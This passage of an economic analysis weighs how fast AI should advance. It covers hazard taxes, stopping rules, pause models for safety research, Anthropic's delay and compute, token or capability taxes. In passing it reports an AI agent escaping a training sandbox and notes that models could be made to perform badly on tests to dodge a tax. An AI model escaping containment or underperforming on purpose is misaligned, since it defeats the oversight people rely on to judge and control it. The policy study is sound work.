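With step hazard, the lasting benefit is worth $b/(\rho+h)$ today, and society should stop when this equals $kL$. The loss $L$ is itself a yearly value divided by $\rho+h$, so the discount rate cancels. If a year of life is worth $v$ times yearly consumption $c$, the rule becomes

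$$b = k\,v\,c$$

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) derives an equivalent rule for a one-time extinction risk. In its model, society should use AI until $v = g/\delta$, where $g$ is the percentage gain in consumption from using it for one more period and $\delta$ is the added risk of extinction.

Under state hazard, the discount rate does not cancel out. The benefit and the added danger both start now and continue, but each year's danger puts all later years at risk. A higher discount rate therefore reduces the weight of the danger more than that of the benefit. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, call the rate of time preference "a double-edged sword" because a higher rate gives less weight to both the extinction risk and the benefits of AI.

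Both stopping rules are based only on the benefit and risk of the next unit of capability. They can fail if the hazard levels off at high capability, as in one of Growiec and Prettner's hazard functions, where it rises with consumption toward a fixed maximum. The next unit may then not be worth its risk even though a much larger advance would be, because the larger advance would bring large benefits for little more risk. One then has to compare the value of stopping with the value of continuing without stopping.

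### An illustrative example

Suppose a year of life is worth six times yearly consumption. Jones gets this figure for the United States from a value of about $250,000 for a year of life and consumption of about $40,000 per person. Let the discount rate be 2 percent and the existing hazard 0.1 percent a year, which adds up to a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe per century. Nothing of value remains afterwards. Apart from the value of a year of life, these numbers are only for illustration. The loss from a catastrophe is then

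$$L = \frac{6}{0.02+0.001} \approx 286 \text{ years of world consumption}$$

The optimal tax on an advance that permanently adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly risk of catastrophe is $0.0001 \times 286/0.021$, or about 1.4 years of world consumption. If the advance instead carries a one-time 0.01 percent risk, the tax is $0.0001 \times 286$, or about 0.03 years (ten days) of world consumption.

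The difference depends on whether the 0.01 percent risk is per year or per advance. A yearly risk of 0.01 percent counts for 48 effective years, so it warrants the same tax as a one-time risk of 0.48 percent. Surveys often don't measure either kind of risk. Gan cites a forecast of a 25 percent chance of misaligned AI taking over by 2100 and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. These figures could describe danger that accumulates every year or comes from a few risky advances.

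No company could pay 1.4 years of world consumption, so in practice the tax would be a ban unless the advance was extraordinarily useful. The advance would have to raise world consumption by 2.9 percent a year permanently under the stopping rule. The single gamble would only have to raise it by 0.06 percent.

New models also arrive in jumps, but the formulas are exact only for small advances. If each of the 14 points that Epoch AI's index gains in a year added 0.01 percentage points of state hazard, a year's progress would raise the hazard from 0.1 to 0.24 percent. Charging the first point's tax 14 times would total 19 years of world consumption. The actual loss would be 18 years, because each point shortens the expected future, so the next point puts less at risk.

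### What changes the answer

The table changes one assumption at a time. Taxes are in years of world consumption.

| Change from the example | Adds 0.01 points to yearly hazard | Single 0.01% gamble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | 0.029 |
| Discount rate of 4% | 0.36 | 0.015 |
| Discount rate of 0.1% | 150 | 0.30 |
| Population grows by 1% a year | 5.0 | 0.055 |
| Only people now alive count | 0.28 | 0.016 |
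| Total existing hazard of 1% a year | 0.67 | 0.020 |
| Survivors keep half their consumption | 0.23 | 0.005 |
| AI danger falls at 10% a year | 0.25 | 0.030 |

Both taxes are proportional to the ratio of the value of a year of life to annual consumption per person. The later *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) puts consumption at $56,000. With the same $250,000 for a year of life, the ratio falls from 6 to about 4.5, and both taxes fall by a quarter. The ratio rises as people get richer, so AI that made people richer would raise the tax on the next advance. In one of the utility functions from *The A.I. Dilemma*, with a risk aversion of 2, doubling consumption raises the ratio from 6 to 13.

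If only people now alive count, and each has 40 more years to live, the state tax falls by almost 80 percent but the step tax falls by only 43 percent. The step tax falls less because a single gamble threatens all of those 40 years, whereas much of a lasting hazard falls on people not yet born. Jones takes a similar approach in his main calculation, which values the remaining life of an average American at about 180 years of consumption. That value would put the step tax at 0.018. He adds a separate term for the welfare of future generations.

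Whether future generations count also affects how much added risk medical progress can offset. As Jones notes, longer lives and existential risk can be measured in the same units. If only people now alive count, an advance that adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly hazard breaks even if it also prevents 1 in 10,000 people from dying each year, or about 800,000 deaths. If future generations count too, preventing that many deaths is not enough, because a catastrophe would also prevent future lives.

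A higher background hazard lowers the tax, as it did for pollution. The estimated nuclear risk of 0.001 percent a year is too small to lower it noticeably, but removing that risk for good would still be worth 0.14 years of world consumption, nearly five times the tax on the one-time 0.01 percent risk. Protection from other risks could therefore justify a one-time AI risk much more easily than it could justify an AI risk of the same size every year.

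Background risk affects the tax most when people care about the distant future. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent, raising that risk from 0.1 to 1 percent cuts the state tax from 150 years of world consumption to 5 years. The very high tax depends on the belief that humanity will be fairly safe once it has dealt with AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that people have mostly asserted such beliefs without defending them strongly.

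The optimal tax also depends on how catastrophe is defined. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mean extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, so the value afterwards is zero. Gan means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which people might survive under better or worse conditions. With the same utility function as above, permanently halving consumption reduces welfare by a sixth as much as extinction does, and a permanent 75 percent cut reduces it by half as much. If consumption fell below a seventh of its present level, survival would be worse than extinction under this function, and the tax would be higher than for extinction.

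Safety research can reduce the hazard from existing AI systems, as natural decay reduces the hazard from past pollution. If all the existing hazard comes from AI, and new methods reduce the danger of every existing system at a rate of 10 percent a year, the state tax falls from 1.36 to 0.25. At the monthly rate in Gan's scenario, it would fall to about 0.03, the same as for the single gamble. If Lifland is right that making superintelligence safe will take many years, the tax should stay much closer to 1.36.

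## What economic models say about how fast to advance AI

The taxes above put a price on a single advance in capability. Choosing a pace also requires knowing what society gains by waiting, and economic models of AI differ mainly on this point. If the risk of each advance is fixed, waiting only postpones that risk. But people may also use the time to learn about the danger, get richer or do safety research.

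### Growth against the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones derived one of the stopping rules in the previous section. In the journal version of that work, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), he asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In the simpler of his two models, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society can use AI for as long as it likes, then stop and keep the gains.

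Under the stopping rule, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because the yearly gain is ten times the yearly risk. That ratio starts at six, as in the earlier example, and how fast it rises with income depends on the curvature of the utility function, measured by risk aversion:

| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end, relative to today | Chance of extinction |
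|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2.4% |

With risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so society keeps accepting the risk of extinction for decades. With higher risk aversion, utility approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. At a risk aversion of 2, people today already have six sevenths of the most utility that consumption could give them. If the alternative is a world that stays as it is, even unlimited wealth would justify at most a one in seven chance of extinction.

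The stopping point also depends on the yearly risk. If that risk were 2 percent instead of 1, society should stop once a year of life is worth five times consumption. The ratio is already six today, so society should never start, whatever the curvature.

Longer lives change the acceptable risk of extinction much more than higher consumption does. Suppose AI poses a single risk of extinction at the outset instead of a yearly one, and would raise growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. People discount the future at 1 percent a year and also have a 1 percent chance of dying each year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction they should accept, counting only their own lives.

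| Risk aversion | AI raises growth | AI also halves mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 59% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% |

A rich person values an extra dollar less than a poor person does, but values an extra year of life at least as much. At an annual mortality rate of 1 percent, people live another 100 years on average, and halving the rate adds 100 more. Jones likewise found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality.

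As with the medical advances considered earlier, the case is much weaker if future generations count too.

In these models, the risk from AI is the same whenever society develops it. The models can therefore show whether AI is worth its risk, but they give no reason to delay it.

### Spending to make AI safer

Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* takes AI development as given and examines how much to spend on making it less dangerous. US government agencies value a life at about 10 million dollars when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about 85,000 dollars). Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

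This willingness to pay is only an upper limit, because spending may not remove the risk. In the model, spending a share $s$ of GDP every year for $T$ years changes the risk of extinction from $\delta_0$ to

$$\delta = (1-\phi)\,\delta_0 + \phi\,\delta_0\,(1-\xi)^{sT}$$

Here $\phi$ is the largest share of the risk that spending can remove, and $\xi$ is the fraction of that share that spending one year's GDP would remove. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent and comes after ten years, and $\phi$ and $\xi$ are both one half.

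The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. That removes two thirds of the avoidable risk and leaves a total risk of 0.67 percent. Halving either the initial risk or the value of life lowers the best share to 8.3 percent. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best share is 5.9 percent.

The best share to spend rises and then falls as spending becomes more effective. It is 7.2 percent if $\xi$ is 0.2, 15.8 percent at 0.5, and 12.5 percent at 0.8. The share falls because a smaller budget then achieves most of the benefit.

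Since nobody knows these inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The initial risk, for example, was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2 percent.

| | People now alive | With modest weight on future people | Risk of up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Simulations where the best share is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
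| Simulations where it is at least 1% | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

The best share is zero when even the first dollar removes too little risk to be worth its cost. This happens, approximately, when

$$\xi\,T \times \text{willingness to pay} < 1$$

with willingness to pay measured in years of GDP. In the baseline it is 0.6 years for the avoidable half of the risk, after allowing for discounting and for people being ten years older when the risk arrives. The left side is then $0.5 \times 10 \times 0.6 = 3$, well above the cutoff. Spending would have to be about a fifth as effective, or the risk a tenth as large, for zero to be best.

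The average of 8.1 percent is for planners who each know the true values of the inputs in their own simulation. A real planner has to choose one budget without knowing them. If the risk is ten years away and the other inputs come from Jones's ranges, that planner's best budget in the same model is about 12 percent of GDP. The best share is zero in a third of the simulations, but wasting some money in those cases does less harm than failing to spend it in the others, so they are a poor argument for spending nothing.

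Jones told Gilson (2026) of Stanford's business school that he couldn't name the exact right amount to spend on safety, but that it was far more than current spending. One percent of US GDP is over $310 billion a year. The optimal amount depends on the assumptions that spending improves safety at a reasonable rate, for which there is no direct evidence, and that spending does not affect the timetable.

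### Waiting to learn about the harm

Another reason to go slowly is that society may learn in the meantime whether a technology is harmful. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that makes many sectors of the economy more productive but may cause great damage. Some sectors that have adopted it may then be unable to switch back. Jones summarizes the result as a case for delaying adoption when the harms are irreversible.

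A simple example shows the mechanism. Suppose that using the technology is worth 1 this period and $G$ in the next. There is a probability $p$ that it proves harmful, which everyone finds out between the two periods. A society that has already adopted it then suffers damage of $D \times G$, while one that waited can decline to use it. If the technology proves safe, both use it in the second period. Adopting early therefore gains 1 and has an expected cost of $pDG$, so it is worthwhile only if

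$$pDG < 1$$

If $p$ is 10 percent and $D$ is 2, society should adopt early when $G$ is below 5 and wait when it is above 5. Faster improvement in a technology can therefore justify slower adoption, because the damage grows with the technology's power while the benefit of starting early stays the same. If people could reverse the adoption without loss, $D$ would be zero and they should adopt immediately.

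Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should be gradual, since sectors differ in how much damage they risk and how easily they could switch back. A company could immediately stop using an AI system that writes advertisements, but removing AI from a power grid would be much harder if nobody remembered how to run the grid without it.

Their argument requires that people can learn from something other than the catastrophe itself. It works well for harms that appear first on a small scale. If the catastrophe is extinction, no one survives to learn from it, but people could still learn beforehand from near misses, from tests or, more slowly, from the absence of disaster, as in Gerlagh and Liski's climate model.

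### When faster growth is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, because society in their model already faces a hazard that stopping growth would not remove. As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to further consumption, so they give up more consumption for safety. The hazard rate may therefore rise at first and later fall toward zero, and faster growth takes society through the dangerous period sooner.

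Suppose this period would last 100 years at the present rate of growth, with a hazard of 0.2 percent a year. The cumulative hazard is then 0.2, which makes the chance of catastrophe 18 percent. Growing twice as fast would shorten the period to 50 years and reduce the chance to 9.5 percent.

Step hazard limits this effect. If it does not depend on speed, it adds the same amount to the total at any pace, and faster is still better. But haste may make each advance more dangerous. Suppose that the advances themselves add 0.05 to the cumulative hazard at the present speed, and that this amount doubles whenever the speed doubles. At a speed of $v$ times the present one, the total is

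$$H = \frac{0.2}{v} + 0.05\,v$$

In this example, doubling the present speed lowers the total risk from 0.25 to 0.20, but quadrupling the speed brings the risk back to 0.25.

The case for acceleration is also stronger if safety comes from wealth and better technology, because faster growth then delivers it sooner. But if safety takes calendar time, for example because researchers need months to run experiments or governments need years to write laws, faster growth leaves society with less protection at each level of capability. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument fits a danger that lasts for generations better than one that arises within a couple of years.

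### A pause for safety research

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University, studies such a short period. It begins when an AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI dominates top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. Catastrophe again means a permanent loss of human control.

A lab in the model divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, half goes to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety. The hazard rate has the form given earlier, in which safety knowledge $S$ reduces both state and step hazard. Research has diminishing returns. If the lab moved all its computing power to safety, 20 times the share at full speed, $S$ would grow only 2.74 times as fast. Extra months are therefore valuable even to a lab willing to devote all its computing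 power to safety.

At full speed, the whole period takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe (a cumulative hazard of 1.386). Capability and danger both rise steeply toward the end. The monthly hazard rate is only 0.0047 when the period begins but reaches 1.20 by the time it ends. If those rates stayed constant for a month, the chance of catastrophe would be about 0.5 percent at the starting rate and 70 percent at the final rate. Three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months.

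Suppose that the lab pauses for a year at the start, while safety research continues at its usual share. At the rate given earlier, 8.3 percent a month, 12 months of research cuts the later hazard to 35.6 percent of its initial level, so the cumulative hazard of later development falls from 1.386 to 0.493. The pause also carries a risk, since the lab's existing system could cause a catastrophe during the year.

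| | Cumulative hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1.386 | 75% |
| During the pause | 0.018 | 1.8% |
| Development after the pause | 0.493 | 39% |
| Pause and later development together | 0.511 | 40% |

The pause adds little danger because the system at the start is still fairly weak.

### Which inputs are assumed

The fall from 1.386 to 0.493 is not evidence that a pause would work this well, because Gan chose 8.3 percent to make the total 40 percent. The 40 percent target is the AI Futures Project's judgment about a somewhat different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assumes that this policy can be treated as a one-year pause.

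The figures of 18 months and 75 percent are also the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan assumes that state and step hazard each make up half the danger at full speed, that three quarters of the danger lies in the upper half of the capability range, and that the danger ends when the period does.

The productivity of safety research matters most. With the total danger at full speed held at 75 percent, the same one-year pause would leave a 57 percent chance of catastrophe if research were half as productive as Gan assumes, 67 percent if it were a quarter as productive, and 76 percent if it did nothing.

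The proportional benefit of the pause depends less on the starting level of danger. If research were as productive as in the scenario, the pause would lower a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed to 10 percent, and a 5 percent chance to 1.9 percent. The cumulative hazard falls by 63 percent in both cases.

The effect also depends on what the lab does with its computing power. If it switches the computing power for capability research to safety research during the year, and afterwards uses no more for capability research than it would have without the pause, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent.

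### Pausing now or later

Stronger AI systems may be better at safety research, and lessons from weak systems may be less useful for strong ones. Both are reasons to pause later rather than earlier. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the timing from the point of view of people alive today. According to Gan, Bostrom's model has several phases, and a later pause can be worth more than an early one.

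Gan tests this idea with a 12-month pause in which capability research makes way for safety research:

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that carries over to the strongest systems | Best month to start |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 |
| Three times as high | All | 0 |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 |

Higher productivity alone does not justify waiting, because a later pause leaves the earlier months less protected and takes place when the system is more dangerous. In the last row, the chance of catastrophe is 27 percent if the pause starts in month 9.2 and 30 percent if it starts immediately. Pausing too early is therefore a small mistake, but pausing very late is a large one because most of the danger arrives in the final three months.

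A rival country limits how long any pause can last. Gan allows a year, the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long the closest rival would need to catch up. He asks whether a regulator can stay within that limit while keeping the hazard below 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be 57 times this ceiling, so research would have to halve it almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months at the fastest possible rate, so the research would take about 17 months. The lab has at most 30 months, including the year of delay. The regulator therefore cannot meet both limits if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed.

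Gan also constructs a policy that keeps both promises if research is at least 69 percent as productive. The lab works only on safety for a year, then develops AI at the original pace while putting all its spare computing power into safety. Computing power doubles every six months, so capability research by then needs only an eighth of it. At 69 percent productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers get nothing for 30 months and so lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service.

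If research is as productive as assumed, a cheaper version with 7.5 months of initial safety work costs 4.1 percent and also leaves an 8 percent risk. Better evidence about safety research would let a regulator choose the cheaper policy with confidence.

A ceiling on the monthly hazard can still allow a high total risk. A lab that stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 for all 30 months would accumulate a hazard of 1.48, which is a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The policies above carry far less risk because their hazard is below the ceiling most of the time.

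### What a delay must buy

A short pause lowers the total risk in Gan's model if

$$m\,R > w$$

Here $m$ is the rate at which research removes later hazard, $R$ is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and $w$ is the monthly hazard of keeping the current system. At the start of the period, $R$ is 1.386 and $w$ is 0.00235, so a month of pause reduces total hazard if it removes more than about 0.2 percent of the later hazard. By month 15.9, this threshold has risen to 8 percent, the most that the usual research effort can remove in a month. After that, pausing adds more hazard than it removes unless the safety effort is larger.

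Slower progress without more safety allows more time for state hazard to build up. If safety research had no effect and the lab cut capability research enough to extend the 18 months to 30, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75 to about 80 percent.

An early pause can lower the risk even when research does nothing to reduce it, if computing power keeps growing during the pause. The lab then moves through the dangerous later stages faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls by about 5 percentage points. This result assumes that moving faster does not make each step more dangerous. If it does, the computing power built up during a pause could raise the risk overall, which is a common objection to pausing.

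The risk reduction also has to be worth more than the benefits lost to delay. The first month of pause in Gan's scenario lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 2.9 percentage points. If a catastrophe would mean losing 286 years of world consumption, as in the earlier example, that reduction is worth more than eight years of consumption. Even if AI would permanently double consumption, a month's delay would lose only one month of consumption at today's level. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 1 percent, the same month of pause would be worth about three months of consumption, and the choice would be much closer.

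Deaths during the delay may be a larger loss. Suppose 1 percent of people die each year, AI would prevent these deaths, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent. For people now alive, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.8 percentage points. A year's pause in Gan's scenario easily meets this condition, but a delay that produced little safety research would not.

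### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the November 2026 essay that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Anthropic could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

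The AI Futures Project estimated how much a six-week delay to Anthropic's training run would slow AI progress. Lifland reports that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is this small largely because Anthropic's research and development continues during the delay.

Anthropic also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on stronger ones. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect if the company keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

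Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and get similar results. They find that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. During the wait, researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one they are waiting for. Amodei's September essay argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not delay superintelligence by that long.

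The effect of a delay depends on its timing as well as its length. A waiting period slows research most when models are improving fastest. In Gan's scenario, this happens near the end, when each extra month is most dangerous. A waiting period long enough to add a full year lowers the chance of catastrophe by 7 percentage points in that scenario, compared with 55 points for a year's pause near the start combined with more safety research.

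Gan's figures also give a rough idea of what Anthropic's six-week delay could achieve. If the whole frontier slowed by two and a half days at the start of his scenario, the extra safety research would remove about 0.7 percent of later hazard. If all the leading labs instead doubled the share of computing power they give to safety for six weeks, without slowing, they would remove about 2.4 percent. The delay may therefore do more good through the work Anthropic does during it than by lengthening the timeline. Better protection against theft could also reduce the danger directly, by keeping powerful models from people who would use them recklessly.

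## Whether a tax could bring about the optimal pace of AI

Anthropic chose its six-week delay voluntarily and bears the cost alone. A hazard premium would instead charge every lab for speed, so slowing down would save money. It could bring about the best pace only if the regulator knew roughly how much danger each advance added, had something measurable to tax, and could count on labs to slow down in response.

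### When developers and regulators disagree

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a developer who can release an AI system to everyone at once or test it on a limited number of users first. Harm to other people grows with the number of users. A test may reveal how large that harm is, and the developer can then expand the release or withdraw the system. The developer bears little or none of the harm and is more optimistic about it than the regulator is.

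One possible tax charges the developer for harm after it happens, much like legal liability. This tax leads to the best outcome if the developer and the regulator agree about the risks, but it can fail if they disagree. Suppose an AI system is worth 1 to each user, and the regulator sees a 10 percent chance that it will do harm of 15 per user. By the regulator's estimate, the expected harm is 1.5, so the system should stay off the market. A developer who puts the chance at 2 percent expects to pay only 0.3 and releases it anyway.

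Limited liability weakens this tax further. If the developer can never pay more than its revenue of 1 per user, it expects to pay only 0.1 even if it shares the regulator's view of the risk. Nobody could collect the tax after human extinction.

A tax paid in advance avoids both problems when the only decision is whether to release, because the regulator can base it on its own estimate. The difficulty is the size of the test. Optimistic developers expect good results, so they overrate the value of testing and want to test on too many people. In the model, a developer's preferred number of test users is

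$$\kappa\left(\frac{\alpha\Lambda N}{\kappa}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

Here $N$ is the population, $\kappa$ is the number of users that would reveal the harm for certain, and $\alpha$ measures how informative small tests are. $\Lambda$ is the expected gain from the information divided by the cost of testing, and a tax on test users lowers $\Lambda$.

To get every developer to run the right test, the regulator would have to adjust the tax to each developer's beliefs. It can't observe those beliefs, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be more worried than they are. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, Gans (2025) found that advance taxes do reach the optimum in a model without such private beliefs.

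A single rate for everyone may still come fairly close to the ideal. Suppose $\alpha$ is one half, the ideal test covers 4 percent of the population, and half of all developers think approval is twice as likely as the other half do. Whatever the rate, the optimists then run tests four times as large as those of the other developers. Under the best single rate, the optimists' tests cover 5.8 percent of the population and the others' cover 1.4 percent, which loses about 10 percent of the net benefit of testing.

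Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator cap the test at the ideal size and then use the results to approve or forbid general release. Since every developer wants a test at least that large, they all run one of exactly that size, and the regulator doesn't need to know what they believe. A tax that took all the revenue of any developer who departed from the ideal size would work equally well, but it would in effect be a cap.

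The advantage over taxes disappears if a release is irreversible, because the test results then come too late to help. The best rule is then to allow systems whose expected benefit exceeds their expected harm and forbid the rest, which a prohibitive tax on the rest would also achieve. The model also leaves out harm that occurs before release, which a decision about release comes too late to prevent. For example, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training sandbox.

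Testing and taxes both depend on the regulator's own estimate of the harm, and even well-informed outsiders struggle to make such estimates. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Yet METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so a regulator with only the published report would know even less.

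### Compute, tokens and capability

A corrective tax needs a base that tracks the harm and that officials can measure. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a poor proxy taxes some harmful activity too little and some useful activity too much. They consider AI taxes to address many problems, including higher electricity prices and lost jobs. For catastrophic risk, they describe capability, probability and expected harm as inherently speculative.

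**Compute.** Computing power is the easiest of the three to count, because it requires chips and electricity. But as Epoch AI points out, better software lets labs reach the same capability with less training compute. If software halved the compute needed each year, the tax on reaching a given capability would halve each year too, unless the rate rose. The tax would also encourage labs to look for such software.

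A tax on all compute also wastes output, because much compute does not help advance the frontier, including the 45 percent that serves customers in Gan's scenario. In 1971, the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, governments should not tax the inputs that firms use, because this leads firms to produce in needlessly expensive ways. Harmful inputs are an exception, but only in the uses that cause the harm.

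If a tax doubles the price of compute and customers respond by using half as much, their loss exceeds the tax revenue by about 19 percent of what they used to spend. The drop in use may reduce misuse of existing models, but it does not directly reduce the risk of training a stronger one.

**Tokens.** AI companies often charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, so they already keep the records a token tax would require. Such a tax would suit harms that grow with use. Faivre and Cen argue that when the harm comes from production and is hard to reverse, a tax should fall on the producer's activity instead. A company would pay no token tax on a dangerous model that it kept in the lab, because it would sell no tokens from it.

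**Capability.** The hazard formulas imply that capability itself should be taxed, and OpenAI has suggested a way to measure it using *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Researchers often report its logarithm, called the loss.

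Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then backed perplexity as the shared measure. Constantin reports that their post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. The proposal is for a cap, but a regulator could use the same measure to tax each reduction in loss.

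Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but describes three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Labs can also game it, and a limit on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

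A tax on loss would have the same problems, because it would leave reinforcement learning untaxed. That could be a large omission, since the reasoning models behind the recent speed-up in Epoch AI's capability index rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

Tests of what models can do would cover both stages of training, but a test stops measuring progress once models get close to the highest possible score. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a widely used test. The best score on it rose from 43.9 percent in 2020 to about 90 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of its questions contain errors, so an honest score can't go much above 93 percent, and a tax on each point gained would now raise almost nothing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research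 are getting harder to measure. A tax on test scores would also give labs a reason to make their models do badly on the test.

A tax on the compute that labs use for capability research may be the best compromise, since it would spare customers and safety research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how labs allocate their compute, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. Labs would have an incentive to label capability research as safety research to avoid the tax, so outsiders would have to inspect their work. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data.

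### Why the first lab should pay more

Any flat tax per unit of compute also fails to match the danger each lab adds, because the first lab to reach a new level of capability usually adds more than labs that catch up later.

Suppose three labs each use the same amount of compute to reach a new level. The first adds an expected loss of 100, and the other two add 10 each. A flat rate that covers the total loss of 120 charges each lab 40. The first lab then pays for less than half of the harm it causes, while each follower pays four times the harm it causes. The tax may drive the followers out of the market while the leader continues.

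Labs that follow the leader can often use better software and less compute, so they would pay somewhat less tax, but this discount need not match the difference in danger between catching up and advancing the frontier. The regulator could charge a higher rate for advancing the frontier, but it would then have to measure capability, and the leader would have a reason to hide its lead. Labs would also prefer to wait for a rival to go first. This would slow the frontier, as intended, but possibly by more than the danger justified.

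A careless lab that catches up with a careful leader may add more danger than the leader did. The case for taxing the leader at a higher rate is clearest for risks that come from the first training run at a new level.

### How rival labs would respond

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* compares three competing labs with the same labs under a common rule. When competing, they move at the full speed of Gan's earlier scenario. The rule that best serves the labs' combined stakes lengthens the dangerous period from 18 months to 69 and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 4.1 percent. By the model's formula, each lab would have to cut the share of its compute used for capability research from 50 percent to about 0.06 percent. The resulting pace is not necessarily best for society, because the calculation leaves out the benefits to customers and the losses to everyone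 outside the labs.

The labs race because each counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, and because each wins more of a commercial prize if it arrives before the others. Gan measures the pressure to race as the smallest reduction in cumulative hazard for which a lab would accept a month of delay. That reduction is about 0.083 for the racing labs. It would be 0.0075 without the prize, and it is 0.0025 under the common rule.

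Removing the prize first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. This share depends on which of the two causes is removed first, and the average over both orders is 65 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, removing the prize first closes 69 percent of the gap, and the average is 44 percent. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed, so these figures describe what could explain such a race and do not measure the motives of real labs.

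Under Gan's parameters, arriving a month earlier is worth about 2.5 percent of a lab's stake because of the prize, and another 0.25 percent because the payoff comes sooner. A tax of about 2.7 percent of the stake for each month earlier that a lab arrives would bring all three labs to the common rule's pace. For a lab with a stake of 1 trillion dollars, that is 27 billion dollars for each month.

A hazard premium that covered only the danger to rival labs would be too small, because it would leave the labs with most of the gain from winning the prize. But a premium that covered the loss to everyone could slow the labs enough without a separate charge for the prize. In the same calculation, it does so once the total loss from a catastrophe is about 11 times the labs' combined stakes, a level that extinction would easily exceed.

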